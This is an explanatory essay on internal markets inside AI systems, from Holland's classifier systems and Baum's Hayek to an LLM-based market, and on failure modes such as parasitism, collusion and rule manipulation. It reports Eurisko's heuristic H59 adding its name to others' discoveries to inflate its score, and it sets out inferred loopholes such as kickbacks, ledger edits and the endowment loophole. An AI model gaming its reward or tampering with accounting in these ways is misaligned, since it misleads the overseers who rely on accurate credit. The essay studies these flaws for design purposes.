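# Parasitism, collusion and rent-seeking in artificial internal markets

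## How an internal market works and where it can fail

In an internal market, the modules of one computing system obtain control or resources by bidding and paying one another. Each module bids, acts and holds its own wealth. It may be a single if-then rule, a short program or, in recent systems, a large language model with its own written instructions. (Older papers often call a module a "classifier", and newer ones mostly call it an "agent".) Modules that take in more than they pay out survive and produce modified copies of themselves, while the operator's software deletes those that go broke. Researchers have built such systems since the 1980s, chiefly to learn long chains of actions that nobody had programmed. A recurrent problem is that a module can grow rich without being useful, by occupying a profitable position, colluding with other modules, or manipulating the rules that decide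 who receives what. Economists use the term rent-seeking for efforts to get wealth transferred to oneself, through position or a change in the rules, instead of producing anything of value.

Markets between separate AI agents are related but have different problems. *Diagon* (2026) simulates a labour market in which language-model agents post tasks and submit sealed bids for them. The agent that posted a task reviews the finished work, then pays between half and all of the winning bid, so *Diagon* measures underpayment, among other things. A single system can avoid this problem because the program that runs the auction can also transfer the money.

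### Why let the parts trade

Any system with many parts needs a way to decide which part acts next. The common solution is a central controller, or orchestrator. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, object that every decision must then go through the controller, which has more to keep track of with each added part. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument in 1945, holding that no central authority can collect all the knowledge scattered among the members of an economy, and that prices make it unnecessary to do so. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, applied this argument to software. A program that sells its output for more than its inputs cost is adding value, as the rest of the system measures it, and can do so without a view of the whole system.

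The other attraction of an internal market is that it helps assign credit. If a problem takes ten steps to solve and the reward comes only at the end, somebody has to work out which steps deserved it. In a long task with many possible paths, that is very hard to do from outside. In an internal market, each module that takes over pays the previous one for the position it inherits. A module can therefore charge more if it leaves the task in good shape, even when the final reward is still far off.

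Trading uses up resources through bargaining and bookkeeping. The economist Ronald Coase used this to explain why firms exist even though markets coordinate well. Below a certain size, he argued, giving orders is more efficient than trading. Miller and Drexler expected the same inside computers, with "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". The system that Qi and colleagues built illustrates the overhead. On one science question, its market held 14 modules and needed three turns to reach a full-marks answer. If every module has to judge on every turn whether to bid, the market makes 42 judgements to produce three actions.

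### The loop in *Economy of Minds*

All the modules in this system run on the same language model, whose weights never change. They differ in their prompts, the written instructions given to the model with the task. Each module has a wake-up prompt, an action prompt, a fixed bid and a balance of currency. An episode is one attempt at a task, and each turn in it runs as follows.

1. The language model reads a module's wake-up prompt together with the current state of the task and answers yes or no. A yes makes the module eligible to bid. Every module goes through this check.
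2. The eligible module with the highest bid wins the turn. A random draw settles ties. If no module is eligible, the episode ends or the turn passes with nothing done, depending on the task.
3. The winner pays its bid to the module that won the previous turn. On the opening turn there is no such module, and the payment goes to the house, the operator's account for fees and for payments that belong to no module.
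4. The winner acts. It may write one step of a derivation, run a search or edit a file. If the environment pays a reward at that point, the winner keeps it.
5. The loop begins again from the new state, until the task is over or the episode reaches its limit of turns.

Step 3 is the bucket brigade, a payment rule that the computer scientist John Holland devised: the module now acting pays its bid to the module or modules that acted just before. Write *b* for the winning bid and *r* for the external reward, meaning currency that enters the market from outside for results on the task. In most tasks *r* is zero until the last turn. The whole of the accounting within an episode is then

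- winner's wealth: *W* becomes *W* − *b* + *r*
- previous winner's wealth: *W′* becomes *W′* + *b*

The population of modules changes between episodes. Every module periodically pays a holding fee to stay in the market. (Qi and colleagues call this fee "rent", but it has nothing to do with rent-seeking.) The software deletes modules that have run out of wealth. To fill the free places, the language model either writes a variation on a rich module's prompt or rewrites a failed module's prompt to correct what went wrong. A new module enters with a bid just above the highest competing bid, which guarantees it one trial, and its bid never changes after that.

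All of this happens during training. For the final test, Qi and colleagues freeze the population and switch off payments, fees, births and deletions, so the auction only chooses who acts.

### One episode with three modules

In an example with invented numbers, module A bids 20 and drafts a plan, module B bids 50 and carries out the calculation, and module C bids 80, checks the result and submits it. The answer is right and the environment pays 100.

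| | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | 20 to the house | 50 from B | 30 |
| Module B | 50 to A | 80 from C | 30 |
| Module C | 80 to B | 100 from outside | 20 |
| House | nothing | 20 from A | 20 |

The gains add up to 100, the same as the external reward, because every bid after the first is both a cost to the buyer and income to the seller. These bids cancel out, leaving only the reward and the opening payment. Only C received anything from outside, but A and B, whose work made C's possible, each earned more than C did.

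If the answer is wrong, the reward is zero. C loses the 80 it paid, while A and B still gain 30 each, which seems unfair if C's only mistake was to use B's calculation. But C will go bankrupt if it keeps losing 80 an episode, and the next-best buyer for B's work may then be a module that bids only 40. B would pay 50 and receive 40, losing 10 each time. If B also goes bankrupt, the loss passes to A. Because bids never change in this system, credit and blame move back only as modules are removed or added, one module at a time over many episodes. Qi and colleagues' training program reduces the initial unfairness. When an episode bankrupts a module, the program deletes it, restores the other modules' earlier balances and runs the task again, so A and B do not keep what they earned from the failed attempt.

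The table also shows that when reward comes only at the end, bids must rise along the chain, because each earlier module profits only if the next winner bids more than it did. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that this fits badly with the habits of human programmers, who give the highest bid to the rule that should take precedence. A high bidder followed by a low one goes broke, however sensible the order. Many programs that a person could write as bidding modules will therefore not survive in such a market.

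### What the market achieved

Qi and colleagues tested their system in five fields. They lead with their result on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems at five levels of difficulty. The population started with planners, executors and verifiers, all running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, and trained on 100 problems, easiest first. Accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0%. A single agent using the same model, with no limits on its role or answer length, scored 51.9%.

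That comparison needs three corrections. First, 57.0% was the best run, and the mean was 43.9%, eight points below the single agent. Second, the experimenters capped each module's output at between 64 and 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to keep any module from solving a problem alone, so some of the rise from 15.9% must be recovery of ability the cap had removed. Third, the single agent's 51.9% is an officially reported score for the model, not the result of a run under matching conditions, which would have included 100 training problems to improve the prompt. The MATH result does support the narrower claim that modules too constrained to do the task separately came to do it together, without anyone designing the division of labour.

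The program did not prescribe the order in which modules acted, and that order changed between science questions. A problem on Josephson junctions, which are superconducting devices, took ten turns and five kinds of module, and verifiers repeatedly won the next turn after an executor acted. By a later question on protein purification, the executors' prompts had come to include many of the verifiers' checks, and the market settled on the sequence of planner, executor and answer.

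It is less clear how much of this the bidding itself contributes. Qi and colleagues removed one component at a time and tested the system on a benchmark of 20 financial research questions. The full system averaged 52.5%, and a single agent with every tool averaged 45.0%. Removing the auction lowered the system's average to 48.0%, a loss of less than one question, since each is worth five points. The average fell to 26.0% without the rewritten versions of failed modules, and to 33.5% without the variations on successful ones. Turnover in the population therefore mattered far more than the auction. The payments still matter, because wealth decides which modules are removed and which leave descendants. The market therefore depends on accurate accounts, because it will keep and copy a module that can acquire wealth without earning it.

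The system also beat its rivals in the remaining fields. The margin was wide for moving data between cloud regions, where its best program reduced the cost to 657, compared with 930 for an established evolutionary method. The margin was small for designing hardware accelerator mappings, where the system scored 39.3 and a single agent using the same model scored 43.1 on a combined measure of energy and delay (lower is better).

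### Where the design came from

Holland's classifier systems, which he set out in full in 1986, were collections of if-then rules that bid for the right to post messages on a shared board. They never formed the long chains of cooperating rules he had hoped for. Baum and Durdanovic attributed this to a problem with ownership. They argued that because many rules were active at once and shared the reward, a rule could profit by being active at the right moment even if its action did harm.

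In 1988 Miller and Drexler published three papers on what they called agoric systems, from the Greek word for a marketplace. They were thinking more about computing resources than about learning. Owners of processor time and memory would charge programs for using them, and the programs would pass the cost on to whomever they served. One of the papers, *Comparative Ecology*, compared markets with biological ecosystems and with Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering new rules of thumb. It concluded that a market wholly inside the computer was a promising basis for evolving software.

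Eric Baum combined the two lines of work in a system he named Hayek. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed that modules set their own bids and that total credit stay constant, according to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025). Baum added strict property rights. His market auctions the whole task to one module at a time, and only the owner may act on it, sell it or collect the reward. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) claims that the price mechanism has three effects. The price of using a module becomes an estimate of the reward that will follow, the auction picks the module with the highest estimate, and a new module enters only if its expected reward is higher than that of its direct competitors. A later version, built with Igor Durdanovic, learned to solve far larger block-stacking puzzles than other learning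 methods could.

Hayek's modules were pieces of evolved code, and most were useless when first created. With a language model, even a clumsy prompt produces a module that can read the task and attempt something sensible. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proposed combining language models with this kind of market in 2025, calling it a neglected opportunity. *Economy of Minds* followed a year later, using essentially Baum's auction and Holland's payment rule.

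### Six ways it can fail

Baum and Durdanovic give conditions that should prevent exploitation in a market like this: everything belongs to some module, every sale is voluntary, and payments between modules neither create nor destroy money. If modules also refuse unprofitable deals, a new module can earn money only by increasing what the outside world pays the system. The faults below arise when one of these conditions fails or when modules stop competing.

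None of them requires a module that schemes. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of twenty language-model agents on arithmetic problems, replacing those that went bankrupt with mutated copies of successful ones. Where the market paid for correct answers, accuracy reached 94%. Where it charged for each token, accuracy fell to 10%, because the terse prompts that survived also produced poor arithmetic. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rule. They also did not trade with one another, so the experiment bears on selection by wealth, which every system described above uses, but not on bidding.

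*Parasitism* occurs when a module collects payments or resources but adds nothing to the system's results. Suppose the three-module episode runs for one more turn after C writes out the answer. A fourth module wins that turn with a bid of 90, which it pays to C, then copies C's answer and submits it, collecting the 100. The parasite gains 10, C's gain drops from 20 to 10, and the answer is unchanged. In Hayek, C can defend itself by bidding more than 90 to keep the turn, as long as it has the money. This costs it nothing, because an owner who wins the auction pays itself. Qi and colleagues fix each module's bid when it enters the market, so there C could only wait for a descendant with a higher bid.

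In *bid collusion*, a coalition (a set of modules acting for joint gain) coordinates its bids so that its members pay less than they would under competition or keep outsiders from winning. Suppose C bids 80 because a rival could finish the task equally well. If the rival agrees to stay out and C takes the turn for 30, the two have 70 to share. B receives 30 for work that cost it 50 to take on, so it loses 20 and moves toward bankruptcy even though it is useful.

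*Inflation* is a rise in bids, or in the stock of currency, that is not explained by a rise in external reward. Once it sets in, a high bid is no longer evidence that a module expects to do well. The obvious precaution is a conserved currency, which modules can transfer or spend but never create.

*Hoarding* is keeping wealth, control or another scarce resource out of productive use. The rule that protected C from the parasite also makes hoarding possible, since an owner who pays itself can keep the task indefinitely and do nothing with it. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest taking a small fraction of the current owner's wealth at every step, so that keeping the task costs the owner wealth.

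*Monopoly* means that one module, or one family of near-copies, wins so regularly that rivals get no real trial. Concentration alone does not prove it. In the science run of Qi and colleagues, descendants of a single executor accounted for nine of the eleven successful episodes, but the prompts in that family had visibly improved. Whether such a market is a monopoly depends on whether a better executor could still have entered it.

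*Manipulation of the rules* is gaining currency or control by altering or exploiting the market's auction, ledger, measure of reward or conditions of entry. Miller and Drexler observed that software has an advantage over human society here, because a program can make a forbidden act impossible, while a legal system can only punish it. The advantage holds as long as the modules cannot access the code that enforces the rule.

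## Choosing a currency that modules cannot create

The designer of an internal market has to choose what the modules will pay with. Any number can serve as money if it buys something, so what matters is who can increase it. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, is an early example of the problem. It was not a market, because its parts did not bid or pay one another, but a score helped decide which parts ran, and the parts could raise that score themselves.

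### The rule that credited itself

Eurisko looked for new concepts and new heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if an operator has often been useful, try to generalise it". It stored each concept as a record with named slots, one of which, Worth, held a number from 0 to 1000. Heuristics were records too, so one heuristic could create, alter and score another just as it could a concept in chip design. A high Worth helped a rule to run, though accounts differ on how directly. Miller and Drexler write in *Comparative Ecology* that the score, which they call "interestingness", determined how processing resources were shared out. Lenat describes a looser connection in his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, where higher Worth was one of several grounds for preferring a rule, along with greater specificity and a shorter running time.

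Some of these scores rested on a test whose results the heuristics could not change. In 1981 Eurisko designed a fleet for a war game called Traveller and won the national tournament with it. During the simulated battles, the Worth of one weapon, the energy gun, fell from 500 to 100, because ships could carry enough armour to make it useless and the ships that relied on it kept losing. The heuristics themselves were scored without such a test, partly on the Worth that other heuristics had assigned to whatever they had helped to discover.

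One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat recalls examining it with some excitement but not being able to see what it did so well. Closer monitoring showed that whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

The evidence for this episode is Lenat's own report. The other two accounts differ from it slightly, and neither seems to be independent of him. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's profile based partly on interviews with Lenat, the heuristic puts its name on high-scoring concepts. In Miller and Drexler's version, it puts its name on other heuristics and reaches the maximum score. According to a forum post, *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the source code has since turned up in public archives, so it may be possible to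 rerun the program and look for the behaviour.

### Freezing the judges

Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually protected a small "meta-level" of code from changes by the rest of the system. According to Miller and Drexler, he also tuned sets of heuristics by hand, and in long runs Eurisko consistently entered infinite loops, which they regard as parasites.

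Miller and Drexler objected that a protected level solves the problem only if it contains everything that assigns value. If it controls only the list of discoverers, H59 can no longer claim credit for other heuristics' work, but an unprotected heuristic that scores others can still evolve to give high scores to useless things. The designer then has to freeze every heuristic that evaluates anything, and none of them can improve.

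Lenat built Eurisko to escape fixed heuristics. Its predecessor, AM (short for Automated Mathematician), started from set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers using heuristics that never changed. After its first 200 discoveries, Johnson reports, the share of its concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that rules written for sets did not suit the new material, and that the program needed to revise its rules as it went. The evidence for this diagnosis is thin, since the share rose only slightly when he added new heuristics to AM by hand. But if he was right, freezing every judge would bring back the weakness he was trying to remove.

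### Kickbacks to favourable judges

A less drastic rule would forbid each heuristic from raising its own score. Miller and Drexler argued that groups of heuristics would then come to reward one another. Suppose a judge, J, regularly gives high marks to a heuristic, H, which gains processing time as a result. Some variant of H may happen to use part of that time to raise J's standing. J then runs more often and gives out more marks, many of them to H. The variant does better than versions of H that don't help J, and it spreads.

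Miller and Drexler call this a kickback. It gives more influence to J, which already favours H, whereas an ordinary bribe is meant to change the judge's mind. Mutation and selection can produce this arrangement without either party planning it. Paying the kickback is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once most of the population follows it, a rare alternative cannot spread.

A ban on kickbacks would be hard to enforce. H could benefit J through one or more other heuristics, and the operator would have to understand what each heuristic did to recognise the arrangement. Heuristics outside the group lose almost all the wasted processing time, so the members have no incentive to waste less. These were predictions about systems like Eurisko, and *Comparative Ecology* cites no observed case of a kickback.

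### Why a closed group cannot gain

Miller and Drexler proposed replacing the score with a conserved currency. Each heuristic pays for the processing time and storage it uses, and for any service that another heuristic provides. Only a mint can issue the currency, and Miller and Drexler assume that the total stays fixed. A judge may still favour H, but only with its own money, so a judge that keeps backing useless work becomes poor. The designer therefore no longer needs to freeze the judges.

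The argument rests on a short piece of accounting. Take any group of modules and let *W* be the sum of their balances. In one round the members pay one another various amounts, receive a total of *X* from outside the group, and pay a total of *C* to the outside for processing and anything else. A payment of *p* between two members enters the sum twice, as −*p* for the payer and +*p* for the payee, and so cancels. What remains is

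change in *W* = *X* − *C*

A closed group receives nothing from outside, so *X* is zero. Its joint wealth cannot rise, whatever the members pay one another, and it falls by *nC* over *n* rounds if the cost per round is constant.

Suppose two modules do nothing except pay each other, again with invented numbers. They start with 60 and 40, a joint wealth of 100, and together spend 5 a round on processing. Each pays the other 10 every round, so only the processing charge reduces their joint wealth, and they are broke after 20 rounds. If their currency is instead a score like Eurisko's, and each can award the other 10 points without losing any of its own, their joint score rises by 20 and falls by 5 every round.

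| Round | Joint wealth in conserved currency | Joint score if awards are free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 115 |
| 10 | 50 | 250 |
| 20 | 0 | 400 |

The cancellation works for a group of any size and for payments that pass through any number of intermediaries. A ring of fifty heuristics paying kickbacks loses money just as the pair does, and nobody has to detect it. (Qi and colleagues use the same cancellation to analyse coalitions.)

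However, conservation only prevents the pair from gaining. The running cost drives them out, and if processing were free they would keep their 100 indefinitely. They would also survive if an outside module paid them 5 a round by mistake. Miller and Drexler accept that a productive module may accidentally support an unproductive one, and they rely on competition from better-run modules to correct this.

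### An argument and its assumptions

The cancellation is arithmetic and holds wherever the ledger is sound. This does not establish whether a conserved currency keeps parasites down in a real evolving system, a question Miller and Drexler addressed by argument rather than experiment. They sketched a market-based Eurisko but reported no run of one, and they described many of the points in *Comparative Ecology* as hypotheses to be tested.

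The test they recommended was to run a system and open it to outside contributors, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod had done. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The winner was a very simple program that cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move. Most of the experts had submitted programs that cheated first, even in the second tournament, when they knew the results of the first. They knew the rules exactly and still misjudged which strategies would do well, which is a reason for caution in predicting how an untried market will behave. Baum later made conservation one of Hayek's rules, but the other rules changed at the same time, so Hayek's results do not isolate its effect.

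Conserving the currency would also probably not have been enough to stop H59. In the market-based Eurisko, whoever uses a heuristic pays a fee that covers its costs plus a royalty for its creators. If H59 could still add its name to the list of creators, it would take a share of the royalties from the true creators. It would grow rich without contributing anything, even though it created no money. Miller and Drexler have the creators agree in advance how to divide the royalties. That contract would keep H59 out if H59 could not alter it.

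The ledger needs the same protection. In a program like Eurisko, whose rules could modify any of the code, a heuristic might have edited its own balance. Miller and Drexler's design therefore also freezes the code that records who owns what and carries out transfers, and it uses cryptography to prevent forged currency. This frozen code is much smaller than a complete set of judges and does not assess which heuristics are good, so it can stay fixed while everything that evaluates ideas continues to evolve.

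### Where money still enters

A whole market needs income from outside, or it would run out of money like the closed pair of modules above. In Miller and Drexler's design, an external funder collects the charges for storage and processing and pays the money back in as rewards for solving problems. Like Lenat's protected level, the funder does not evolve, but unlike that level, it judges only end results. Modules can invest their own money in intermediate work that they predict will earn a reward later, and they lose that money if the prediction is wrong.

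Selection then favours whatever meets the funder's criteria. If a module can meet them without solving the problem, it still earns genuine currency, and accurate accounting does not prevent it from keeping that currency. Conservation lets the operator judge value where currency enters the market, which leaves fewer things to judge, but it does not make those judgements correct.

The amount of reward seems to matter too. Qi and colleagues found that on MATH, cutting rewards to a fifth lowered mean accuracy from 43.9% to 39.0%, and quadrupling them lowered it to 40.9%. They conclude that performance depends on a balance between incoming reward, fees and survival. These drops are small compared with the 13-point gap between the mean and the best run at the standard setting, so they are weak evidence for any particular amount.

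Unpaid debts can also create currency. The training procedure that Qi and colleagues published does not check whether the winner of an auction can afford its bid. Suppose a module with a balance of 10 pays 80 to a module that holds 50. The balances become −70 and 130, which still add up to 60. If the software then deletes the bankrupt buyer, its debt disappears but the seller keeps its 130, so the total rises by 70. A module could enrich itself this way if it had an ally that could be sacrificed.

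Their procedure avoids the problem by restoring balances after a bankruptcy, so the seller's balance returns to 50. An operator who uses the same payment rule without this step would need to reject any bid that exceeds the bidder's balance.

### The endowment loophole

New modules need something to bid with before they have earned anything. In *Economy of Minds* each one starts with a fixed endowment, and its parent pays none of it. Every birth therefore adds currency to the market. Write *E* for the endowment and *N* for the number of children that a group produces in a round. Counting the children as members, the group's accounts become

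change in *W* = *X* + *NE* − *C*

The following attack is inferred from this accounting and has not been observed. Suppose modules could create offspring at any time and set their own bids. A parent wins a turn and creates a child with an endowment of 100. The child bids all 100 for the next turn, which the bucket brigade pays to the parent. The child can then go bankrupt without doing anything useful, while the parent keeps the 100 and creates another child. With one such birth every 20 rounds, the idle pair that went broke after 20 rounds could survive indefinitely. The group gains currency without contributing anything, even though every transfer conserves currency.

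Qi and colleagues' rules leave much less room for this. Their training program controls when births happen and caps the population. Newcomers also cannot choose their bids, because each one bids the highest competing bid plus a premium. If a rival would have bought the parent's position for 60 and the premium is 1, the child pays 61, and the parent receives 1 more than it would have received anyway. As long as an unrelated module is ready to buy, the parent's extra gain each time the child wins is limited to the premium.

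The limit is weaker when the highest competing bid is the parent's own. If the parent would have won again with a bid of 60, it would only have paid itself. The child enters at 61 instead, and the parent receives 61 from the child's endowment. The parent gives up the turn and any income that would have followed, so it profits only if the turn is worth less than 61, as it would be when the attempt is already failing. The child still has 39 left, so it does not go bankrupt and the program does not reverse the payment.

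An operator could close the loophole by making parents fund their children. A birth would then be a transfer within the group, and the term *NE* would disappear from the group's accounts. Miller and Drexler had a similar idea. In their design, the creators of a new module own shares in its later earnings, so they have a reason to invest in it.

Requiring parents to fund newcomers could do serious harm in *Economy of Minds*. The newcomers that mattered most in its financial research test were rewritten versions of failed modules, whose parents are often bankrupt and could not pay for them. Either the house would have to supply the money, or a rich module would have to invest in correcting another module's mistakes. If the house supplies it, the fixed bid is necessary, because an operator who lets newcomers choose their own bids can expect to lose some of the endowments.

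### A payer who is deceived

Conserving the currency does not protect a module from paying for something worthless. If a module falsely reports that it has checked a calculation, and the next module pays 50 to take over, the ledger still balances. Miller and Drexler reasoned that a group can gain money only from a solvent outsider that "presumably, either receives or expects to receive some valuable service". A false expectation satisfies that condition, and they expected fraud to remain a problem in computational markets.

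A market that endows newcomers keeps supplying a bad seller with new buyers, even though any buyer that keeps making the same mistake eventually runs out of money. In *Economy of Minds*, each newcomer is certain to buy one turn. If the previous turn belonged to a module that falsely claimed to have checked the work, that module receives part of the newcomer's endowment without needing offspring or an accomplice.

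## Paying only the modules that contributed

A payment rule that creates no currency can still pay the wrong module. The simplest rule is to divide each reward equally among all the modules active when it arrives, which requires no judgement about what each one did. Holland's classifier systems worked this way. Baum argued that equal division lets useless modules earn enough to survive, and he designed Hayek so that every reward has a single owner.

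### How a classifier system divides its money

In a classifier system, some messages on the shared list describe the environment, and the rest come from if-then rules. When messages on the list match a rule's condition, that rule may post its own message in the next step. Some messages cause an action, such as moving a robot. Many rules can be active at once.

Every rule has a number called its strength, which is both its wealth and the basis of its bid. In Holland's *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (1985), the bid is

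*b* = *c* × *r* × *s*

where *s* is the rule's strength, *r* measures how specific its condition is, and *c* is a small constant such as 1/8. Specific rules bid more because a rule that needs more information before it fires is more likely to suit the situation. The highest bidders become active and pay their bids to their suppliers, the rules whose messages satisfied their conditions. A rule with several suppliers pays them equal amounts. If the environment pays a reward, every rule active in that step receives an equal share of it.

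Holland considered parasites. Suppose a rule C can act only when it has received a message and the environment is in the right state. A useful supplier posts the message and puts the environment into that state, while a parasite only posts the message. C then often fails to fire, so the parasite receives no payment to cover its own bid and loses strength until it can no longer compete.

This argument works when the parasite acts instead of the useful supplier. Holland set aside what he called the "more interesting case", in which both are active at the same time. In that case, the useful supplier prepares the environment, C fires, and C divides its payment equally between the two. If C pays 40 and the parasite bid 10, the parasite receives 20 and gains 10 each time from the useful supplier's work.

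### The profit in being present

An irrelevant rule can also profit when the reward arrives. In an invented example, the environment pays 100, split equally among four active rules, one of which is irrelevant to the task. The irrelevant rule paid 10 to be active and receives 25, so it gains 15. The three useful rules also receive 25 each, but would have received about 33 without it.

If the parasite's bid stayed at 10, its strength would grow by 15 every time. In Holland's formula the bid rises with strength, which slows the growth but does not reverse it. A parasite that starts with a strength of 100 and always bids a tenth of it goes to 115, then 128.5, and levels off near 250, where its bid equals its share of 25. It can stay there as long as the other rules keep earning the reward. Meanwhile, its bids go to whichever rules supplied its message, and those rules may be just as irrelevant.

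A rule can also profit while doing harm. If the parasite's action interferes with the others and cuts the reward from 100 to 60, its share is 15, and with a bid of 10 it still gains 5. It breaks even only when the reward falls to 40. Other rules have the same incentive to join, and as long as being active costs 10, each newcomer profits until ten rules are dividing the 100. By then each of the three useful rules also receives only 10, and any that must bid 15 for its place will go broke.

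Baum and Durdanovic call this a tragedy of the commons, the ecologist Garrett Hardin's term for the ruin of a shared pasture when each herder gains by adding another animal. In a classifier system, the shared resource is the reward, so a change that makes one rule richer may leave the whole system worse off.

### Evidence from classifier systems

The evidence that parasites caused the trouble in real classifier systems is indirect. Baum and Durdanovic cite a 1989 critical review by Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg for the finding that these systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules. Parasites that drain the income of useful rules would produce that result, but so could slow credit or the mismatch described earlier, in which a high bidder followed by a low one goes broke. Holland acknowledged that a rule acting *n* steps before the reward benefits only after about *n* repetitions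 of the whole sequence, and a rule early in a long chain may lose its strength before then.

His solution to slow credit was a rule that stays active throughout a plan. In his example of going home, the details vary with where the car is parked and which errands need doing, but a general "going home" rule is active from start to finish, so it receives a share of the reward on arrival. On the second trip, it passes some of that share to the rule that started the plan, however long the journey is.

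This bridging rule complicates the case against shared rewards because it earns money as the parasite does, by being active when the reward arrives. A designer cannot tell from the payments whether such a rule connects the steps of a plan or merely stays active. Ending payments for being active removes the parasites but also loses the shortcut that the bridging rule provides.

*Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) addressed the same difficulty of long sequences of rules between rewards. The main alternative to the bucket brigade is to wait until the episode ends and then credit every rule that fired during it. In a chain of ten rules, the first then receives credit after one success instead of about ten. But episode-based credit also gives parasites more opportunities, because they can collect credit by firing at any point in the episode.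 Under Holland's scheme, a parasite has to be active in the step when the reward arrives or when a buyer pays its suppliers. Over many episodes, a harmful rule will tend to have a worse record than its rivals, but a rule that does nothing and always fires alongside useful rules will have the same record as they do.

In *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment* (1989), Liepins and colleagues combined the bucket brigade with two other techniques, grouping rules into chunks and averaging credit backwards, and got better results on simple mazes in limited experiments. Wilson instead began in 1995 to judge each rule by how accurately it predicted the consequences of its action, so a rule's accumulated payments no longer decided whether it survived.

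### One owner at a time

Baum kept selection by wealth and changed what a module could own. In Hayek, only the current owner of the task can act on it or collect a reward, so a module's profit from a turn is

next winner's bid + reward − its own bid

In the example with four active rules, the irrelevant rule could no longer pay 10 and collect 25. To receive anything from the environment, it would have to own the turn in which the reward arrives, and a module able to finish the task would pay up to nearly 100 for that turn. If the irrelevant rule won the turn anyway and its action did not complete the task, no reward would come. Competition pushes the price of the turn towards what it is worth, so this protection disappears when there is no competitor.

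Conserving the currency is not enough to create this kind of ownership. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) compares Hayek with a design of Schmidhuber's from 1987. That design kept total credit constant, but a module could take money from another and use it for something that did not help the system.

Baum also had a theoretical result to support his design. The abstract of his 1998 manifesto, which the Emergent Epistemology Salon reproduced in *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007), compares this result to the first theorem of welfare economics. That theorem holds that in an ideal competitive market, nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. In Baum's version, rational modules, including those with limited computing power, will collaborate on the task if they have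 the right economic structure. Hayek's modules began as random code and were far from rational, so Baum's result did not apply to them at first. He conjectured that irrational modules would lose their money to better ones until the market worked as the result describes, and he needed experiments to test this.

Hayek also differs from *Economy of Minds* in how its modules bid and reproduce. Each module simulates its own program on the current state and estimates the value of the state it would reach. It bids the lesser of that estimate and its wealth, so it cannot go into debt to another module. A module with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself and pays the copy's starting capital from its own wealth, in return for about a tenth of the copy's profits. Because the parent pays, births add no currency to the market, which closes the endowment loophole.

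Baum and Durdanovic published the bids from one solved puzzle in Rush Hour, a game in which the player slides cars around a six-by-six grid to free a marked car. Four modules took part, and the reward was 13. The payments below are calculated from those bids, before taxes and the parents' shares.

| | Paid | Received | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1052 | 6.749 to the house | 7.369 from 1011 | 0.620 |
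| Module 1011 | 7.369 to 1052 | 9.208 from 1006 | 1.839 |
| Module 1006 | 9.208 to 1011 | 13.741 from 1198 | 4.533 |
| Module 1198 | 13.741 to 1006 | 13 from outside | −0.741 |
| House | nothing | 6.749 from 1052 | 6.749 |

The gains add up to the reward of 13. Module 1198 also won a fifth auction with a bid of 13.853, but it already owned the turn and so paid itself. It had slightly overestimated the position's value and lost money on this puzzle, although it made a profit on others. The modules that had brought the puzzle close to a solution kept their earnings.

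### The Blocks World experiments

Baum tested Hayek mainly on a version of a puzzle called Blocks World with four stacks of coloured blocks. One stack is a template, *n* blocks high. The other three hold the same set of colours in a random arrangement. The program has to build a copy of the template on one of these three by moving blocks from the top of one stack to the top of another, then declare that it has finished. It earns a reward of *n* if the copy is correct, and nothing if it wrongly declares that it has finished or uses too many moves. The next block it needs may lie under many others, so solutions can be very long.

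Baum's first version, from 1996, learned to solve puzzles of any size, but only if he also rewarded each action that made partial progress during training. Those rewards already identified many of the useful steps, so this version only weakly tested whether the market could find them on its own.

The version that Baum and Durdanovic described in 2000 received a reward only at the end. They trained it on increasingly large puzzles, and in most of the successful runs the modules had a built-in function that counts how many blocks, starting from the bottom, already match the template. With this function, the system solved nearly all puzzles with a 100-block template. Its best run solved almost 90% of those with 200 blocks in three colours, using hundreds of modules in sequence.

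Through their bids, the modules divided the work into three roles that no one had programmed. Each module's bid was roughly proportional to the number of correct blocks its actions would leave. About a thousand "stackers" each tried a different way of adding blocks, and the one that would add the most won the auction. When a wrong block lay near the bottom of the copy, all the stackers bid low, and a "cleaner" with a small fixed addition to its bid could win and clear the stack. At the end, a "closer" won and declared the puzzle finished.

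| System | Count of correct blocks supplied? | Template height solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek, best run | Yes | 200 blocks, almost 90% of the time |
| Hayek | No | About 50 blocks |
| Hayek, winner drawn at random in proportion to bid | Yes | Never more than 6 blocks |
| Neural network, on an easier version | Yes | About 8 blocks |
| Neural network, on an easier version | No | 4 blocks |
| Genetic programming, best run | Tested with and without | 3 blocks 70% of the time, 4 blocks 30% |

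Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs by mutating and recombining them, is the most informative comparison because it used the same programming language as Hayek. Hayek's much better results are good evidence that dividing the work among trading modules helped. They do not show that single ownership was the reason, because Hayek also separated a module's bid from its wealth, conserved money, charged for computing and required parents to fund their children. Its modules could also perform long sequences of moves before the next auction. Baum and Durdanovic considered this critical because progress is very hard to recognise after a single move.

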